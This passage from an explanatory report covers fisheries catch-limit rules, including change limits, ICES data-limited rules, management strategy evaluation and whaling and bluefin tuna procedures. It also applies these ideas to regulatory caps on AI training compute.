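Much of the year-to-year change in an estimate is error. Suppose a stock stays the same size, managers allow a fixed share of the estimate to be caught, and σ is 0.36. If errors are independent from year to year, the catch limit falls by more than 20% or rises by more than 25% in about two years out of three. But successive assessments share most of their data, so their errors are similar. If the correlation between consecutive years' errors is 0.8, changes that large occur in about one year in three. With the same correlation, they occur in about six years out of ten under the ICES slope, where the catch limit varies with the square of the estimated stock.

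A change limit removes part of this noise. If one bad survey lowers the calculated catch from 100,000 tonnes to 60,000 and the next survey restores it, a fleet with a 20% limit on cuts lands 80,000 in the bad year. A limit on increases similarly reduces the extra catch after a survey that is too high. But change limits delay the response to real changes just as much, and managers usually can't tell a real change from a survey error until more data arrive.

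### The swing in mackerel advice

In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024), the advised catch for 2025 was already 22% lower than the year before. Larger changes followed:

| Year of catch | Advised catch (t) | Change from previous advice | Latest SSB estimate behind the advice (million t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 576,958 | −22% | 2.77 |
| 2026 | 174,357 | −70% | 2.74 |
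| 2027 | 352,938 | +102% | 3.2 |

The estimated stock was nearly the same in the first two rows. Judging by ICES's catch scenarios, the cut of about 403,000 tonnes came in nearly equal parts from the benchmark's lower FMSY, the slope, and the extra clause for stocks below Blim.

The increase for 2027 followed the stock's return to just above Blim, which Havforskningsinstituttet credits to lighter fishing and the arrival of two-year-olds. Those two-year-olds were one of the two most abundant age groups in the summer 2026 survey of the Nordic seas, according to *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026). That survey was also more precise than the previous one, with a relative error of 17% instead of 28%, possibly because the ships sampled the richest areas more heavily.

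If the extra clause had not lowered the 2026 advice, the increase for 2027 would have been 18% instead of 102%.

Some news outlets reported the 2027 advice as an increase and others as a cut, because they compared it with different figures. The advice is 102% higher than the previous advice, as Strong reported, and 11% lower than the expected 2026 catch of about 400,000 tonnes, as NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) gave both figures and quoted a French scientist, Youen Vermard, who considers the stock still overfished.

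A change limit has to specify which of these figures it starts from. A 25% limit on increases would have held the 2027 catch to about 218,000 tonnes if it started from the 2026 advice. If it started from the 299,010 tonnes that four states adopted as their TAC, it would have allowed 374,000 tonnes and had no effect. The actual catch is the worst starting point of the three, because a fleet that exceeded its limit one year would raise the limit for the next. Lecourrier.vn reports that mackerel catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

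### Designs in use

The simplest design is to cap cuts and rises at the same percentage, such as 20%. But a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise leaves the catch limit 4% below where it started, so repeated noise in the estimates pushes the limit down. The draft mackerel strategy in the four states' agreement, published by the UK Government, avoids this by allowing cuts of up to 20% and rises of up to 25%, since a 25% rise exactly reverses a 20% cut.

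A more cautious design allows larger cuts than increases. For some stocks without a full assessment, ICES lets its catch advice fall by up to 30% but rise by at most 20%. This allows a faster response to a real problem, but a 30% cut made after a false alarm takes two years to reverse.

World Tuna Day's *ccsbt convention area* (2026) notes that each change to the total allowable catch (TAC) for southern bluefin tuna must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes, in either direction. The minimum spares members from renegotiating quotas over trivial amounts. The maximum is about 15% of the recent TAC of 20,647 tonnes, but would be half of a 6,000-tonne TAC. Because it is fixed in tonnes, it permits proportionally deeper cuts when the TAC is already low. For 2027–2029, the maximum limited an increase based almost entirely on high commercial catch rates, which gives some protection if those rates turn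 out to be misleading.

The tuna TAC also stays the same for three years, so fleets know their quota in advance and governments bargain less often. ICCAT's *Press Release 2025* (2025) announced a constant TAC of 30,844 tonnes for western Atlantic skipjack from 2026 to 2028. A multi-year limit is riskier for a short-lived species like skipjack than for bluefin, because most of the stock can be replaced by new fish before the next decision.

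A catch limit can adjust very slowly if it is set for several years at a time and each change must be small. The journalist Edward Carver describes such a rule for South Pacific albacore, another tuna. It sets a baseline of 56,096 tonnes a year, but the limit may fall by at most 5% in each three-year period. Boats caught roughly 65,000 tonnes in 2024. A limit that started at that level would need three cuts, or nine years, to reach the baseline.

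When a new assessment changes the acceptable biological catch, US councils may phase in the change over up to three years, but federal guidelines don't allow the catch to exceed the overfishing limit in any of those years. Suppose the old acceptable catch was 90,000 tonnes and the new one is 60,000. Equal steps would be 80,000, 70,000 and 60,000. If the new overfishing limit is 66,000, the council must cut the catch to 66,000 at once and can phase in only the last 6,000. The phase-in can therefore use up only the buffer for scientific uncertainty, which lies between the acceptable catch and the overfishing limit.

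Other rules suspend the change limit when the stock is low. Under the draft mackerel strategy, it would not apply if SSB were at or below the trigger. With the present trigger of 4.12 million tonnes, the change limit would not have reduced the swing in 2026 and 2027. Had it applied anyway, the 2026 catch limit could not have gone below 461,566 tonnes. ICES's scenarios suggest that a catch of that size would leave about a 66% chance of the stock being below Blim a year later. The suspension is therefore sensible, but it removes fleets' protection from swings in the range where the slope makes them largest.

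Removing the limit on yearly changes below the trigger also creates a jump in the TAC at that point. If the old TAC is 800,000 tonnes and the formula gives 500,000, the new TAC is 640,000 when the stock is just above the trigger and 500,000 when it is just below. A small error in the stock estimate can therefore determine which TAC applies.

The mackerel states have also sought stability in other ways. They may carry up to 10% of an unused quota into the next year, or overfish by up to 10% and have the excess deducted from a later quota. The draft strategy would suspend both options when the stock is below the trigger, but the interim agreement allows them now, although the stock is well below it. In June 2026 five governments also asked ICES to test rules that never reduce fishing to zero (ICES, *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules (HCRs)*,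 2026). The minimum F would be between 0 and 0.1, and a minimum of 0.1 would have allowed a 2026 catch of roughly 238,000 tonnes. The governments asked ICES to point out any sudden step in the advice, presumably with the jump at Blim in mind.

No clause covers every case, so managers may also want grounds for setting aside the whole strategy. ICES's *North Sea herring LTMS exceptional circumstances* (2026) includes a request from the EU, the UK and Norway to identify such grounds for herring.

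### What a delayed cut costs

Suppose the TAC is 100,000 tonnes and a new assessment shows that the correct level is 40,000, a cut of 60%. With a 20% limit on cuts, the TAC reaches that level only in the fifth year:

| Year | TAC (t) | Catch above the correct level (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 64,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 51,200 | 11,200 |
| 4 | 40,960 | 960 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 0 |

The fleet takes 76,160 tonnes too much, nearly two years' catch at the correct level. This assumes that the correct level stays at 40,000, but the extra fishing lowers it. The logistic stock used earlier shows by how much. If managers believed it was 500,000 tonnes and it is really 200,000, a harvest rate of 20% means cutting the catch from 100,000 tonnes to 40,000. From then on, assume that they know the stock's size exactly:

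| Change limit | Total catch over five years (t) | Stock after five years (t) | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249,000 | 323,000 | Keeps growing |
| Cuts of at most 20% a year | 278,000 | 232,000 | Grows, several years behind |
| Cuts of at most 10% a year | 369,000 | 87,000 | No fish left in the ninth year |

The 20% limit gives the fleet 29,000 tonnes more over five years but leaves 91,000 tonnes less fish in the sea. By the fifth year, the fleet catches 42,000 tonnes with the limit and 60,000 without it. The limit slows the decline in catches now but makes later catches smaller, a trade-off that a company close to bankruptcy might reasonably prefer.

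The risk of collapse rises abruptly, though. A stock that is really 120,000 tonnes recovers if managers cut the catch at once, but under the 20% limit the fleet catches the last of it in the fourth year. When managers choose a change limit, they are in effect guessing the largest error they will have to correct.

Published simulations also include errors and random recruitment. In the New England tests by Mazur and colleagues, the rule with a change limit rebuilt cod when the assessment model was correct, but it and the other rules failed when the model was incorrect. In Mildenberger and colleagues' haddock results, the trigger that protected the stock also made catches less steady, which suggests a trade-off. A manager who used a change limit to smooth those catches would lose some of the protection.

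Such results can become outdated. ICES tested a long-term mackerel strategy in 2020, but the four states acknowledge that it is no longer precautionary, given the catches and model changes since then. They asked for every new option to be tested with and without the change limit, over 5, 10 and 25 years.

### Change limits on a training cap

AI developers have similar reasons to want stability, since they order chips and build data centres years ahead. In a fishery, limiting yearly changes delays a needed correction, but the catch limit eventually reaches the right level. A training cap has to fall every year just to hold effective compute steady as algorithms improve, so a limit on yearly cuts can keep the cap too high permanently.

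If the cap may fall by at most 20% a year, the effective compute it allows grows each year by 0.8 times the yearly factor of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly factor | Yearly cut needed | Growth in permitted effective compute, one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 1.9 | 47% | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| 3 | 67% | 2.4× | 14× |
| 13 | 92% | 10.4× | 1,125× |

A 20% limit works only if progress is at most 1.25 times a year. All the central estimates described earlier are higher, except the one from small-scale ablations, whose upper bound is about 1.5. A symmetric percentage limit of the size fisheries use would therefore make the cap ineffective.

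Limiting the yearly change to a fixed amount works no better. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could fall by 2 × 10²⁵ a year while algorithms improved threefold each year. After four years, permitted effective compute would be 16 times the intended level, and in the fifth year the cap would reach zero and ban all training. A cap held constant for three years would let effective compute grow 27-fold.

The regulator could still announce a multi-year schedule of falling caps, such as 10²⁶ FLOP for the first year, 3.3 × 10²⁵ for the second and 1.1 × 10²⁵ for the third. Developers would know their limits in advance, which is most of the benefit of stable limits for them. Effective compute would stay constant if the assumed annual factor of 3 were right.

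The regulator could then limit yearly changes in the assumed factor instead of the cap. Suppose the factor starts at 3 and may rise by at most 25% a year. If true progress is 4, the regulator uses 3.75 in the first year and 4 after that, and permitted effective compute ends up only 7% too high. If true progress is 13, permitted effective compute grows 21-fold in three years. This design therefore works for modest errors, but it needs a clause that suspends the change limit when the error is large.

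A limit that applied only to increases in the cap would work at any rate of progress. The regulator could tighten the cap as far as the evidence required but would loosen it slowly. Slow loosening can make a fishing fleet lose years of catch, but it does less harm with a training cap because the correct cap keeps falling. If the regulator assumed 13-fold progress for one year when the true figure was 3-fold, the cap would be 4.3 times too low. If the cap were then left unchanged, the correct cap would fall to the same level after about 16 months.

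The American phase-in would also work for AI training caps, because it never permits a catch above the overfishing limit. If a regulator had set the cap at half the level that would reach the ceiling on effective compute, it could delay a cut until algorithmic progress had used up that margin. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, that would take between seven and eight months.

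## Setting a limit without an assessment

Most of the rules described so far start from an estimate of stock size. Managers also need catch limits for the many stocks whose size scientists cannot estimate, because no survey covers the fish, the catch records are short or the models do not fit. About 60% of the more than 260 stocks that ICES advises on are data-limited in this sense, according to Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*.

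### Sorting stocks by their data

ICES sorts stocks into six categories and has separate rules for each:

| Category | What scientists have | Usual basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full assessment with a forecast | The sloped rule or an agreed plan |
| 2 | A simpler model of stock growth | A forecast, with the catch at a low percentile |
| 3 | A survey or other index that shows the trend | Rules that use the index |
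| 4 | Mainly Norway lobster, with densities from similar grounds, or a long catch series | Density and life history |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short catch series | Recent catch or advice, often cut by 20% |
| 6 | Negligible landings, mostly bycatch | Recent landings or advice, often cut by 20% |

The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* describes the American equivalents as of early 2019. Most regional councils had three or more tiers, while New England had none. The Pacific council's top category required a model that follows ages or lengths, the second required at least one index, and the third relied on past catches or expert opinion. The South Atlantic council's lowest level was a decision tree. If the council's scientists thought a larger catch would do no harm, the limit was the third-highest catch of 1999–2008. If they were worried about a stock that boats target,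 the limit was the median catch for those years.

### The 2-over-3 rule

In 2012 ICES introduced a simple rule for stocks with an index but no assessment:

new advice = previous advice × (mean index of the last 2 years ÷ mean index of the 3 years before)

The advised catch could rise or fall by at most 20%. ICES then cut the result by a further 20%, the precautionary buffer, unless evidence showed the stock was in good condition. After making this cut, it waited three years before considering another. The advised catch could therefore fall by up to 36% at once (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) but rise by only 20%.

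The rule follows the trend but has no target. If overfishing has reduced a stock to a tenth of its healthy size and the index then levels off, the ratio is 1 and the formula leaves the catch unchanged. Only the precautionary buffer can lower the catch.

### The rfb, rb and chr rules

ICES has been replacing the 2-over-3 rule with three others since 2021. Fischer (2025), in *cat3advice*, a software package with a tutorial, works through them for plaice in the western English Channel, where the advised catch for 2022 was 1,742 tonnes. The rfb rule multiplies the previous advice by four terms:

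new advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m

- The trend, r, is the old 2-over-3 ratio. The plaice index averaged 0.81 in 2020–2021 and 1.10 in 2017–2019, so r is 0.74.
- The fishing-pressure term, f, is the mean length of the fish caught, divided by the length expected at a sustainable fishing rate. Heavy fishing removes fish before they grow large. The plaice averaged 319 mm against a reference of 344 mm, so f is 0.93.
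- The biomass safeguard, b, reduces the advice when the latest index is below 1.4 times the lowest value on record. The latest plaice value was 1.03 and the trigger 0.39, so b is 1.
- The multiplier, m, adds caution, and scientists chose its values by simulation. It is 0.95 for slow-growing species and 0.90 for somewhat faster ones. The example uses 0.95.

The result is 1,134 tonnes. The reference length comes from a formula, not from a study of this stock:

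reference length = 0.75 × length at first capture + 0.25 × maximum average length

With lengths of 264 and 585 mm, the formula gives a target of 344 mm. It assumes that natural mortality is 1.5 times the species' growth coefficient and that fishing at a rate equal to natural mortality gives roughly the maximum sustainable yield. The target is wrong if either assumption is wrong.

The rb rule is for stocks without reliable length data. It drops f and lowers m to 0.5, which gives 643 tonnes. ICES regards it as a last resort because it has no target, so m reduces the advice every time scientists apply the rule.

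The chr rule (for constant harvest rate) starts from the index instead of the previous advice:

new advice = latest index × target harvest rate × b × m

The target is the average ratio of catch to index in past years when the fish caught were longer than the reference length. Plaice never reached the reference length of 344 mm in the years with data, so Fischer used 330 mm for illustration. Two years qualified, which gave a target of 2,212 tonnes per unit of index. With m at 0.5, the advice is 1,138 tonnes.

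All three rules let the advice fall by at most 30% or rise by at most 20%, unless b is below 1. The table adds the old rule for comparison:

| Rule | Calculated catch (t) | Catch after the change limit (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-over-3 | 1,287 | 1,394 |
| 2-over-3 with the 20% cut | 1,029 | 1,115 |
| rfb | 1,134 | 1,219 |
| rb | 643 | 1,219 |
| chr | 1,138 | 1,219 |

The change limit raises all three new results to the same figure, so the choice between them makes no difference at first, but it matters later. If the index stays level, the rb rule lowers the advice by 30% every two years, leaving only 17% of the original catch after ten years.

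### Limits from catch records alone

For stocks in categories 5 and 6, the standard ICES method is to repeat the recent catch and cut it by 20% every three years. Amaro and colleagues criticize this method because the cuts are too slow for an overfished stock and needlessly strict for a healthy one, and nobody knows which kind a given stock is.

The logistic stock used earlier shows both problems. Suppose the fleet has been catching 100,000 tonnes a year and the first cut takes effect at once. If the stock is really 200,000 tonnes, it shrinks despite three cuts, and in the ninth year too few fish are left to fill the limit. If the stock is 800,000 tonnes, the limit still falls to about 33,000 tonnes by the thirteenth year, a third of what the stock could yield.

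Sometimes even the starting catch is unknown. In one case ICES advised a 20% cut from the average catch of the last three years but could not give the figure in tonnes, because the landings data were too uncertain.

American councils often multiply average catch by a scalar based on a guess about how heavily the fleet has fished the stock. Average catch measures what boats took, not what the stock can support, so it may be too low a limit for a lightly fished stock and too high for one in decline. The Caribbean council's 2019 draft rule would have allowed up to about 2.7 times the 75th percentile of past landings for stocks with low vulnerability.

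The Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* instead adds a margin based on how much landings vary. If experts think recent catches are sustainable, the overfishing limit is mean landings plus two standard deviations, and the default acceptable catch is the mean plus one. If they think catches may be unsustainable, the overfishing limit is the mean and the default acceptable catch is 75% of it. With mean landings of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 30, the default acceptable catch is 130 tonnes or 75 tonnes, depending on the experts' opinion.

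Depletion-corrected average catch, which some councils also use, allows for the fact that a new fishery partly lives off the original stock. That part of the catch cannot continue, so the method divides the total catch by more than the number of years:

sustainable catch = total catch ÷ (n + Δ ÷ (0.4 × c × M))

Here n is the number of years, Δ is the fall in the stock as a share of its unfished biomass, M is natural mortality and c is the ratio of FMSY to M. The 0.4 assumes that the stock is most productive at 40% of its unfished size. Suppose a fleet caught 1,000 tonnes in ten years, an average of 100 tonnes a year, and that M is 0.2 and c is 0.8. If the stock fell by 50 percentage points, the sustainable catch is 56 tonnes a year. A fall of 20 points gives 76 tonnes a year, and a fall of 80 points gives 44.

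But without an index, nobody has measured the fall. Cope (2023), in *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum*, points out that catch-only methods take the condition of the stock as an input, so their results are not evidence that the stock is healthy. Cope also warns that an agency may set a simple limit to satisfy the law and then never revisit it.

### Why ICES replaced the older rule

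In *Using a genetic algorithm to optimize a data-limited catch rule*, Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues (2021) simulated 29 stocks, from slow-growing to very fast-growing species. In one scenario, fishing pressure rose for 25 years until the stocks were badly depleted. Each rule then set the catch for 50 years, in 500 runs of the simulation. Under the 2-over-3 rule, stocks ended at or below the biomass that produces MSY, and the risk of falling below Blim was generally high.

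The precautionary buffer did not prevent this, partly because it depended on identifying stocks in poor condition. In earlier tests on 12 stocks, the model used for this check correctly classified 99% of stocks in good condition but only 42% of those in poor condition. At that rate, any given check would have missed more than half of the stocks that needed the cut.

Before tuning, the rfb rule scored worse than the older 2-over-3 rule for most stocks on a combined measure of stock size, catch, risk and stability. For pollack, the untuned rule let the stock settle at about 1.5 times the biomass that produces MSY, which in the logistic model gives up a quarter of the possible yield. Fischer and colleagues then used a search algorithm to adjust the rule's settings for each stock, and the tuned version scored better than both the untuned rule and the 2-over-3 rule. They recommended phasing out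 the 2-over-3 rule in favour of rules tuned to each stock.

That search set no fixed limit on risk. ICES's *Tenth Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on LIFE-history* (2020) added a penalty when the risk of falling below Blim exceeded 5%. Lowering the multiplier was enough to meet this standard for pollack, but the catch was low. For fast-growing species, meeting it meant catching little or nothing. *Consideration of risk limits for fisheries management with limited data* (Fischer, 2021) shows that the calculated risk also depends on the length of the simulation, the assumed errors in the data and the definition of Blim, so a 5% standard is less exact than it looks.

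Catch limits for anchovy, sprat and similar short-lived fish need to respond faster. The ICES workshop recommended dividing the latest index value by the mean of the previous two, with a change limit of 80% and a biomass safeguard. In simulations this reduced the long-term risk to about 5%. A 20% change limit was the riskiest option tested, because the catch could not change fast enough to match a stock that might halve in a year. But the recommended rule gradually lowers catches, and ICES's *Workshop on Data-limited Stocks of Short-lived Species (WKDLSSLS2)* advises replacing it within about ten years to avoid major losses.

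For categories 5 and 6, Amaro and colleagues describe a possible successor that uses trends in the catch and the mean length of the fish. If either falls, the advised catch drops by 20%. If at least one rises and neither falls, it increases by 10%. In simulations, the long-term risk was around 5% for most stocks that started above half the biomass that produces MSY. More depleted stocks did worse, but the current method also misses the 5% standard. The default version uses only three years of data, so the slope depends entirely on the first and last years, and one bad sample can reverse it. ICES may be able to use the new rule in 2027.

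Several simple methods led to severe overfishing in the New England simulations by Legault and colleagues, but simple methods do not always do worse than full assessments. For Channel plaice, scientists tuned the chr rule on simulated versions of the stock, and it produced a larger catch than either the rfb rule or the usual ICES rule for fully assessed stocks. The usual rule did not fully meet the precautionary standard in those tests. A simple rule tested on the stock in question can therefore be safer than a full assessment with badly chosen reference points.

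### Whether better data pay

Like the marine mammal formula, the new ICES rules partly reward better data with a higher limit, which gives fishing companies a reason to pay for surveys and sampling. For Channel plaice, length data raise the calculated catch from 643 to 1,134 tonnes. Because of the change limit, the first round of advice is the same with or without length data, but if the index and the mean length then stayed the same, the next advice would be 1,074 tonnes with length data and 853 without. In simulations of plaice, cod and herring, the new rules were no riskier than the rule for fully assessed stocks, and with generic settings they gave smaller catches. Tuning them to each stock made up most of the difference, so building a simulation also led to larger catches.

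The older rules often gave less protection to stocks with less data. The 2-over-3 rule left depleted stocks at high risk, and the catch-only method fails the 5% standard. Under the Gulf rule for catches thought to be sustainable, noisy records can raise the limit. If recording errors double the standard deviation from 30 to 60 tonnes, the default acceptable catch rises from 130 to 160 tonnes. Better records would lower it again. The rule puts the risk of exceeding the overfishing limit at 16%, but that limit also comes from past landings, so the figure doesn't measure the risk to the stock.

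The Pacific council's system cuts more where data are poorer, but not as much as it could. The council can use fixed cuts of 25% for its middle category and 50% for its lowest, but it has instead used the P* method, which gave cuts of 17% and 31% with the original σ values.

Even a well-designed penalty may not persuade companies to pay for a survey. A company that suspects a decline may prefer the default limit to a survey that could reveal it. One company's survey also benefits every other quota holder. The reward for surveying has to outweigh both deterrents, and the limit must be able to rise. Amaro and colleagues note that the present method for categories 5 and 6 never raises the catch, and they think a rule that could do so would encourage data collection.

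### A default training cap

In a year without a credible estimate of effective compute, a regulator could create its own index by measuring how many FLOP its staff need to train a small model to a fixed loss on a secret text, using the best public methods. If they needed half as many as the year before, the regulator would halve the cap. Like the ablation experiments, this index would miss secret methods and gains that appear only in large training runs, so the regulator should use it only to tighten the default, not to loosen it. Like any training cap, the default should also tighten every year, and a fisheries-style cut of 20% every three years would be far too slow. The regulator could instead assume progress at the upper end of the last accepted interval. With the estimate by Ho and colleagues, that means dividing the cap by 5.3 each year instead of 2.8, so after one year developers could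 nearly double their cap by supplying data that confirmed the central estimate. After two years without data, the cap would be 28% of the level implied by the central estimate. This would give developers a strong incentive to supply the data, but it could be a serious mistake if the data were missing for reasons they could not control, so the regulator should set a deadline for replacing the default with a new estimate.

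## Testing the rule by simulation

Most of the evidence for buffers, slopes and change limits comes from simulations, because nobody can try several rules on the same stock in the same years. Fisheries scientists call the method management strategy evaluation (MSE). They program artificial stocks whose true size they know, manage each one by applying a rule to imperfect data, and record what happens to the fish and the fleet over several simulated decades.

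Cooke (1999), in *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms*, explains that scientists should test whole rules instead of single catch limits because the risk in this year's limit depends on how managers will set later ones. A catch of 100,000 tonnes may be safe if managers will cut the limit quickly after a poor survey, but disastrous if they won't. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, in *Management strategy evaluation*, add that forecasts that assume a fixed catch overstate the risk because they leave out managers' reactions to new data.

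### The steps

1. Managers and fishing groups say what they want, and analysts turn each aim into a number. "Avoid overfishing" might become a chance of at most 5% a year that the stock falls below 20% of its unfished size. Punt and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average catch, its variation and the effect on the stock.
2. Analysts build several operating models. Each one is a possible true stock, with its own natural mortality, recruitment and history, and analysts fit it to real data where they can.
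3. The computer generates the surveys and catch records that an agency would have for that stock, including their errors.
4. The estimation method turns those data into an estimate, and the rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. The simulated fleet takes its catch, which may differ from the limit because crews misreport or ministers ignore the advice.
6. The operating model removes the catch, adds growth and new recruits, and moves on a year. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for at least one or two generations of fish.
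7. The computer runs the whole period again with new random errors, hundreds or thousands of times for each operating model.
8. Analysts put every competing rule through the same random draws, so that luck does not favour one of them, and managers choose between the results.

A single short run can be done by hand. In this one, the logistic stock used earlier starts at 300,000 tonnes, and the fleet exceeds every limit by 10%. The table compares a constant rate of 20% with the sloped rule, which sets the limit at 20% of the stock but lowers that percentage when the stock is below a trigger of 400,000 tonnes.

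| Year | Error in the estimate | True stock, sloped rule (t) | Limit, sloped rule (t) | True stock, constant rate (t) | Limit, constant rate (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40% | 300,000 | 84,000 | 300,000 | 84,000 |
| 2 | −20% | 292,000 | 27,000 | 292,000 | 47,000 |
| 3 | +25% | 344,000 | 86,000 | 323,000 | 81,000 |
| 4 | −10% | 340,000 | 47,000 | 322,000 | 58,000 |
| 5 | | 378,000 | | 345,000 | |

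The sloped rule leaves 33,000 tonnes more fish in the sea, but the fleet catches 28,000 tonnes less over the four years and its catch limit varies more. With perfect estimates and a fleet that kept to its limit, the sloped rule would have brought the stock to 413,000 tonnes. Punt and colleagues recommend including a run like this because it shows the most that better data could achieve.

Simulating four years with one set of errors shows very little about how well a rule works, so analysts repeat the simulation many times. An evaluation for bowhead whales used 100 runs per trial and one for Pacific sardine used 10,000. If the true risk is 5%, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.2 with 10,000.

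Managers also have to specify which risk they mean. If a stock has a 5% chance of being below Blim in each of 20 years, independently of the other years, its average risk is 5%, but its chance of being below Blim at least once is 64%. A rule could therefore meet a 5% standard for average risk but miss it by a wide margin for the risk over the whole period.

### Operating models that can break the estimator

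If the simulated stock behaves exactly as the assessment model assumes, the only errors left are random noise, and almost any sensible rule will do well. Analysts run this easy case to find mistakes in their code and to discard rules that fail even here. A proper test needs simulated stocks that violate the model's assumptions. Mazur and colleagues, for example, doubled the natural mortality of simulated cod while the assessment kept the old value.

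Punt and colleagues list the problems that have most often made catch rules perform poorly in past evaluations: natural mortality or recruitment that changes over time, surveys whose bias changes, catch rates that don't reflect a decline in the stock, and inaccurate catch records. An equivalent test of a training cap would simulate possible histories of algorithmic progress that the regulator's method estimates incorrectly.

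The simulated data can be too clean even when the biology is difficult. Programs often generate fish ages from the same statistical distribution that the assessment assumes, which makes even a small sample look very informative. Real samples are messier, so Punt and colleagues recommend checking that simulated assessments are wrong by about as much as past ones were. Edgar and colleagues found large disagreements between assessments of the same stock, so a simulation in which estimates were rarely more than 10% off would be too easy a test.

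When two sets of data conflict, the recommended practice is to build a separate operating model for each. For northern cod in the 1980s, that would have meant simulating one stock that matched the trawlers' catch rates and another that matched the research survey. A catch rule would have had to work for both stocks, rather than for an average of the two.

Running the actual assessment inside the simulation takes a lot of computing. For pollock in the Gulf of Alaska, 100 runs of 45 years took a fast desktop computer more than three weeks. Many analysts use a shortcut that skips the assessment and adds random error to the simulation's true biomass. Of 18 European evaluations that ICES reviewed in 2013, only four had simulated the actual assessment. In a 2008 comparison, the best rule under the shortcut was different from the best rule under the full simulation. Faster computers have made full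 simulations easier since then, but analysts who use a shortcut still need a few full runs to check it.

### Reference tests, robustness tests and weights

Analysts usually divide the operating models into two sets. The reference set contains the most plausible versions of the stock, and managers choose a rule mainly on those results. The robustness set contains less likely but possible versions, which show whether the chosen rule would fail badly if one of them turned out to be true. *Evaluation of performance of candidate management procedures for the North Atlantic swordfish* (Hordyk, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used nine reference models and five robustness models. The reference models varied the rate of natural mortality and how well recruitment holds up when there are few spawners.

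To decide how plausible each version is, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) ranks every assumption in a trial as high, medium or low, and the trial gets the lowest rank among its assumptions. If the scientists cannot agree on how to rank an assumption, it counts as medium. They ignore low-ranked trials, and for the others they fix in advance how well a rule must protect the whales. In 1996 Butterworth, Punt and Smith proposed formal criteria for the ranking, such as whether data from the same species or a similar one support the assumption. The IWC never adopted them, and rankings still rest almost entirely on expert judgement.

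Numerical weights are harder to agree on, but managers need them to calculate a single probability across all the models. Suppose a rule meets its target in 85% of runs with an optimistic model and 45% with a pessimistic one. With equal weights, its average success rate is 65%, which fails a 70% standard. If the optimistic model gets twice the weight, the average rises to 72% and the rule passes. An average can also hide an unlikely model in which the stock collapses, so managers should see the results for each model as well.

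### The whaling procedure

In the early 1980s, the IWC agreed to pause commercial whaling. Hammond and Donovan write that one reason given was that scientific uncertainty ruled out calculating safe catch limits with the methods then available. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the wording of the decision implied that better science might one day allow limits above zero. The commission's Scientific Committee then set out to design a procedure that would avoid its earlier difficulties.

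Several teams of scientists proposed competing rules, and the committee tested them all in the same trials, each of which simulated 100 years of whaling. In some trials, surveys consistently overestimated the number of whales, or past catches had been twice what was recorded. In others, the sea's capacity to support whales changed, or a disaster killed a large part of the population. The rules had to keep catch limits fairly stable, protect depleted stocks and allow as large a catch as those two aims permitted.

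The Catch Limit Algorithm won, and Cooke uses it as an example of how repeated testing can improve a rule. It needs only past catches and survey estimates with their errors, and it sets the limit at the percentile described in the section on buffers. It became the core of the Revised Management Procedure, under which catch limits fall to zero if no new survey arrives within a set time.

The work took eight years. The IWC adopted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota, because the pause is still in force. The scientific work had removed one reason for the pause, but many member governments also opposed whaling itself. Norway, which objected to the pause and still hunts minke whales, sets its own quotas with a version of the algorithm.

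A related procedure did come into use for the bowhead whale hunt, which Indigenous hunters in Alaska and Russia carry out under IWC limits. Several teams competed from 1995 to write the rule, and in 2003 the commission adopted an average of the two best entries. Scientists later raised the possibility that the whales belonged to two separate stocks, which the original trials had not covered. In 2007 they tested the rule in simulations with two stocks, found that it performed about as well as before, and left it unchanged.

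### Two bluefin procedures

The commission for southern bluefin tuna used management strategy evaluation (MSE) to choose its 2011 formula. Its members asked for a 70% chance that the stock would reach 20% of its unfished abundance by 2035. Analysts then tuned each candidate rule until it just met that target, so members could compare the catches at equal risk. The current Cape Town Procedure aims for a 50% chance of reaching 30% by 2035.

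The stock had passed 20% of its unfished level by 2023, at least 12 years earlier than the 2011 target required, and the TAC has more than doubled from about 9,400 tonnes in 2011. This is a good record, but we can't tell from a single stock how much of the recovery came from the rule and how much from strong recruitment. The early recovery also suggests that the rule was more cautious than the members had asked for.

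Atlantic bluefin tuna needed more complicated models because its two stocks mix in the open ocean. One spawns mainly in the Mediterranean and the other, which is much smaller, mainly in the Gulf of Mexico, but boats on the American side catch fish from both. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas adopted a joint procedure in 2022. The procedure called for at least a 60% chance that each stock would be neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, and at most a 15% chance that it would fall below 40% of the biomass that produces MSY.

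The procedure set yearly limits of 40,570 tonnes for the eastern area and 2,726 tonnes for the western area for 2023–2025, then raised them to 48,403 tonnes in the east and about 3,080 in the west for 2026–2028. Governments have so far accepted the formula's results without the long quota disputes of earlier years. The fish can live for decades, so two rounds of limits are too few to judge how the population is responding.

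### Exceptional circumstances

The exceptional circumstances clause in the southern bluefin procedure applies when new data fall outside the simulated range, because the tests then no longer show how the rule will behave. Punt and colleagues consider such a clause standard good practice, but their review of the field found that most procedures outside South Africa lacked one. The procedures for southern bluefin tuna, West Greenland halibut and eastern Canadian pollock were among the exceptions.

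The range has to be wide enough to avoid constant false alarms. If an agency checks three independent data series each year against their 95% ranges, at least one will fall outside in about one year in seven, even if the operating models are right. The agency should therefore investigate an unusual value before deciding whether to change the catch. Southern bluefin managers did this in 2012 and 2026, when they reviewed unusual data and kept the TAC set by the procedure.

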